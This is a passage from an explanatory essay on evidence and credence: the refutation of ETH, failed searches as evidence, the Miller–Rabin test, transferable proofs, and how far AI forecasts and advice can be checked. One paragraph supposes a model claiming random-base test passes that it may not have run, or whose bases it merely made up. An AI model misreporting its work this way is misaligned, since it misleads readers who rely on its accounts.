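and now it should be 0.5. The refutation doesn't supply a faster method, and Fortnow stresses that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. It only removes a reason for believing them. The 0.5 used to be a minor ingredient that she had little cause to think about, and it has become her entire opinion.

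The most famous question in the field is whether P = NP, meaning whether 3-SAT and thousands of equivalent problems have methods whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts think they do not. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow says his view has not wavered, and the new algorithm gives him little hope of a breakthrough. It is far too slow to show that P = NP, and it does not help with problems such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT requires too many switches.

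P = NP would make ETH false, so ruling out ETH eliminates only possibilities in which P and NP differ. Someone with 0.9 credence in ETH should then multiply her credence in P = NP by 1 / 0.1, or 10. If she started at 0.02, she should go to 0.2, which is a big change. If she started at 0.001, she should go to 0.01, and could fairly say that she was as firmly convinced as ever that P ≠ NP. Fortnow's steadiness is therefore reasonable if he was already nearly certain that P ≠ NP, or if he never had much credence in ETH.

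Expectations about practical computing should hardly change. Szeider calculated how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's algorithm beats trying every setting. For the faster version, the number of switches and conditions must reach 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, far more than any computer could store. Only a proof could have shown that the algorithm beats trying every setting, because no experiment could use a puzzle that large.

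ETH's failure also bears on the evidence for similar conjectures. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch published the reasons he'd had two years earlier for believing ETH and two other hardness conjectures. His main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. All three conjectures were disproved in the same month, though a fourth that he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

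A failed search is strong evidence that there is nothing to find only if the search would probably have succeeded otherwise. Suppose people have looked for a fast algorithm for decades without finding one. If the probability of missing an existing algorithm was only 0.1, their failure has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises a credence of 0.5 in the conjecture that none exists to 0.91. If that probability was 0.8, the ratio is 1.25 and the credence rises only to 0.56. October's results suggest that the probability was often closer to 0.8 than to 0.1. A pattern among settled questions can properly change credences about unsettled ones, as it does for a logical inductor. Gasarch has proposed a weaker replacement for ETH, and he should be less sure of it than he was of the original.

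### Is this number prime?

Some calculations can make a mathematical claim extremely probable without proving it. Encryption programs need large primes, and they usually find them by picking odd numbers at random and testing each one. Roughly one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 binary digits (about 309 decimal digits) is prime, so a sensible credence that such a number n is prime, before any testing, is 0.0028. Like Gaifman's figures, this one comes from a comparison class.

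The Miller–Rabin test writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd. It then picks a random number a, called the base, between 2 and n − 2, and calculates the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. It squares this remainder up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder after division by n each time. If the first remainder is 1, or any of the remainders is n − 1, n passes. For n = 15, n − 1 is 2 × 7. With a = 2, dividing 2⁷ = 128 by 15 leaves a remainder of 8, which is neither 1 nor 14, so 15 fails.

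A prime passes for every base, so a failure proves that a number is composite, even though the test doesn't find a factor. A composite passes for at most a quarter of the bases. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 4, and ten passes with independently chosen bases have a ratio of at least 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576:

new odds ≥ 0.0028/0.9972 × 1,048,576 ≈ 2,944.

The credence that n is prime is then at least 0.9996. The same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 0.011 after one pass and 0.74 after five.

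A composite number has at most about a one in a million chance of passing the test ten times. The chance that a number passing all ten times is composite can be higher, up to about one in 2,900, because composites are far more common than primes among the numbers tested. In practice the risk is much lower, because most composites fail for nearly every base. Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved in 1993 that if a random odd number of this size passes just once, the chance that it is composite is less than one in a trillion.

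Their result does not apply to a number someone else chose, perhaps to deceive. François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite that passes the Miller–Rabin test for every prime base below 307. For such a number, the chance of passing each round is guaranteed to be at most 1/4 only if the tester picks the bases at random.

Mathematicians don't accept repeated passes of a probabilistic primality test as proof that a number is prime. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that they have no good epistemic reason for this policy. A composite number has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰ of passing a hundred rounds. Mathematicians accept proofs with a much higher risk of error, including proofs that leave out steps, proofs so long that few people have read all of them, and proofs that depend on computers. Many proofs that check thousands of cases also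 give no insight into why their results are true, so the lack of such insight doesn't justify rejecting the test.

Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that acceptable proofs are transferable, unlike the randomized primality test. A proof is transferable if a suitable expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without relying on the author's word. An author who runs the test can publish the ten bases she used, and a reader can repeat every calculation, but the reader can't tell from the paper whether she picked the bases at random. If a composite number passes for a quarter of the bases, a dishonest author who tried forty would expect about ten passes and could publish only those.

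Fallis is right about someone who just wants to know whether a number is prime. She can pick her own bases and run the test herself in well under a second, and it would then be unreasonable not to believe the result. Easwaran is concerned with what a published argument can pass on to strangers, and there the distinction matters. Random methods can sometimes serve both purposes. Other programs search at random for a certificate of primality, a set of numbers from which anyone can verify that n is prime. The certificate's validity doesn't depend on how the program found it, as with the two factors on the calculator.

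If a model writes that it tried ten random bases and got ten passes, its reader is in the position Easwaran describes. She has to trust that the model did the calculations, reported all of them, and chose its bases at random, which is doubtful if it just wrote down numbers that looked random. She would do better to run the test with her own random bases or ask for a certificate.

Anyone can check a Lean proof without trusting its author by running the kernel again. Easwaran's account leaves room for computer proofs, which an expert can examine and repeat. But the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, according to Computational Complexity, so nobody is going to be convinced by considering each step. The short proofs by O'Donnell and others meet Easwaran's requirement more directly. Such proofs take work to produce. According to Novaknown, OpenAI's first account of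 its refutation was so hard to read that a team spent ten days rewriting it before publication.

A checked proof can also settle a question without satisfying the person who asked it. In *Even more on AI and math*, a mathematician describes an AI proof that resolved one of his own open problems but was very hard to read. It was well written on the surface, but the AI had pushed through complications where most people would have stopped to look for a simpler idea. He was glad to know the answer but still wanted a better proof.

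### Forecasts, values and the worth of research

For most questions people ask models, no certificate can show that the answer is correct. If a model predicts a recession within two years, a program can check the arithmetic behind the forecast, but the conclusion can't be derived from known facts. The outcome will show whether the prediction was right, but too late for anyone who has to act now, and a single outcome is little evidence of how reliable a forecaster is. If a model gives a 70% probability to events that happen 60% of the time, it takes about 130 resolved forecasts, on average, to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the lower figure.

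A reader can test related forecasts for coherence before the outcomes are known, as Andrews and Sarkar did with stock returns. If the forecasts fail the test, at least one of them is wrong, but they could pass and still all be wrong.

Value judgements can't be checked against a later outcome. Suppose a model advises a city to build a clinic rather than a park. One could write its advice as a deduction: the city should do whatever adds the most years of healthy life, the clinic adds more than the park, so the city should build the clinic. Lean's kernel would accept a formal version, but this would barely help, because everything people disagree about is in the premises.

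Part of the advice can still be checked. The claim that the clinic would add more healthy years is factual, so the city can look for evidence. A resident can also test whether the model applies its principle consistently by asking about two other projects where the same principle favours the park. If the model switches to a different principle without giving a reason, she knows that something other than the stated argument is driving its advice. If it is consistent, she still has to decide whether she agrees with the principle.

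Appraisals of research can be only partly checked this way. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true but not that it matters, and mvidmar notes that Lean can't check whether somebody else has already published the argument. A literature search can partly answer that question. An editor can directly measure how reliably a model finds errors. She takes 100 papers she believes to be sound, plants a mistake in 50, and asks the model which ones are flawed. If it flags 40 of the 50 altered papers and 10 of the others, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

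There is no similar test for importance. The editor could use old papers, whose influence is now clear, but a model has probably learned from its training data which of them became famous. With new papers she would have to wait years to see which ones other researchers used, and even then some good work would have gone unnoticed.
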